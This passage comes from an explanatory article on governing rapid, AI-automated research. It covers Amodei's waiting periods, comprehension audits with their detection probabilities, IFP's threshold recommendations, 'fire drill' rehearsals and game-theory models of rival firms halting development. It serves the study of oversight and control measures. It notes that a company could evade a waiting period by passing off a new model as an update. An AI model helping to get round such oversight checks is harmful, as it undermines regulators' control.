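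Amodei's waiting period doesn't depend on anyone detecting the onset. If each model helps build the next, a 75-day wait, the middle of his range, would allow at most five generations a year. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow 26. The wait automatically slows development more as research speeds up. A 75-day wait lengthens a one-year development cycle by about a fifth, but makes a one-month cycle three and a half times as long.

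The previous model can still do research during the wait, though, and a company might pass off a new model as an update to an old one. A regulator would need a definition of "new" and a way to see which models the research teams were using.

#### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose to measure whether people still understand the research, however fast it moves. Auditors pick a piece of work, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible for it for perhaps 90 minutes. The staff can use AI to find and display material, but must explain the design, the code and the results themselves. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since the whole field understands that poorly.

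The authors think this is needed because AI is starting to produce more than people can pay attention to. They quote an OpenAI researcher who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Under their proposal, a failed audit pauses the work and every release that depends on it until the team fixes the gap. After repeated failures, the unit loses its right to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal.

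The auditors don't need to check everything. If teams fail to understand a quarter of their work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one case. If they fail to understand only 5 percent, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance, so the auditors would also have to look for warning signs when choosing what to audit.

Mistaken failures would be fairly common, but each would hold up only one piece of work. Suppose auditors wrongly fail one sound team in 20, perhaps because its members are nervous or speak English as a second language. A quarter with 17 audits would then have a 58 percent chance of at least one mistaken failure. The audits would show when people had lost track of the research, which could happen before or after the pace changed. They would not detect the onset by themselves, because a team could understand all of its research and still be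 working ten times as fast as before.

#### The Institute for Progress's plan

IFP wants the government to set thresholds for specific kinds of automated research that are likely to pose severe risks. If research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff to spreading existing AI through the economy or to making further automation safer. Progress could still be much faster than today's. A false alarm would do less harm than a general halt would, since customers would at least get more computing power. IFP warns that without such preparation, a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

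IFP's 23 recommendations focus mostly on what the government would need before it could intervene. Congress would require companies to disclose how they manage automated research, and would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. The center would write guidelines for managing rapid improvement and help industry build a data centre whose use outsiders could verify. Intelligence agencies would learn to monitor computing power abroad. IFP chose these measures partly because they would be useful, or at least inexpensive, even if automated research never took off. That makes them easier to adopt in response to a general warning, but none of them would slow automated research by itself.

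#### Rehearsals

In May 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic Institute's research agenda, which includes the question of how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion. Axios describes the drill as a tabletop exercise to test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. It could reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to order a halt, or that no one in a minister's office can read a chart of AI capabilities.

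The organisers would then have to fix the problems they found. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a respiratory virus spreading from China. It exposed confusion over which agency was in charge and shortages of money and medical supplies. Covid-19 arrived within months, before officials had solved these problems.

#### Rivals who watch each other

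A trigger that binds one company may only give another the lead. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia that Clark summarises in *Import AI 468*, models two firms developing a technology that may destroy them both. The firms race until disaster comes if they trust each other very little, but two rational firms almost always stop if they trust each other a great deal. At levels of trust in between, either outcome can be stable.

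In a model of two rival firms developing a hazardous technology, faster detection of what the other is doing can help or hurt an agreement to stop early. Each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, and it loses little by waiting for that confirmation if detection is quick. So at moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first destroy the agreement, and only very fast detection restores it. The model assumes that both firms know exactly how the hazard grows as they develop the technology. In reality, there are more than two companies, and they disagree about how large the hazard is.
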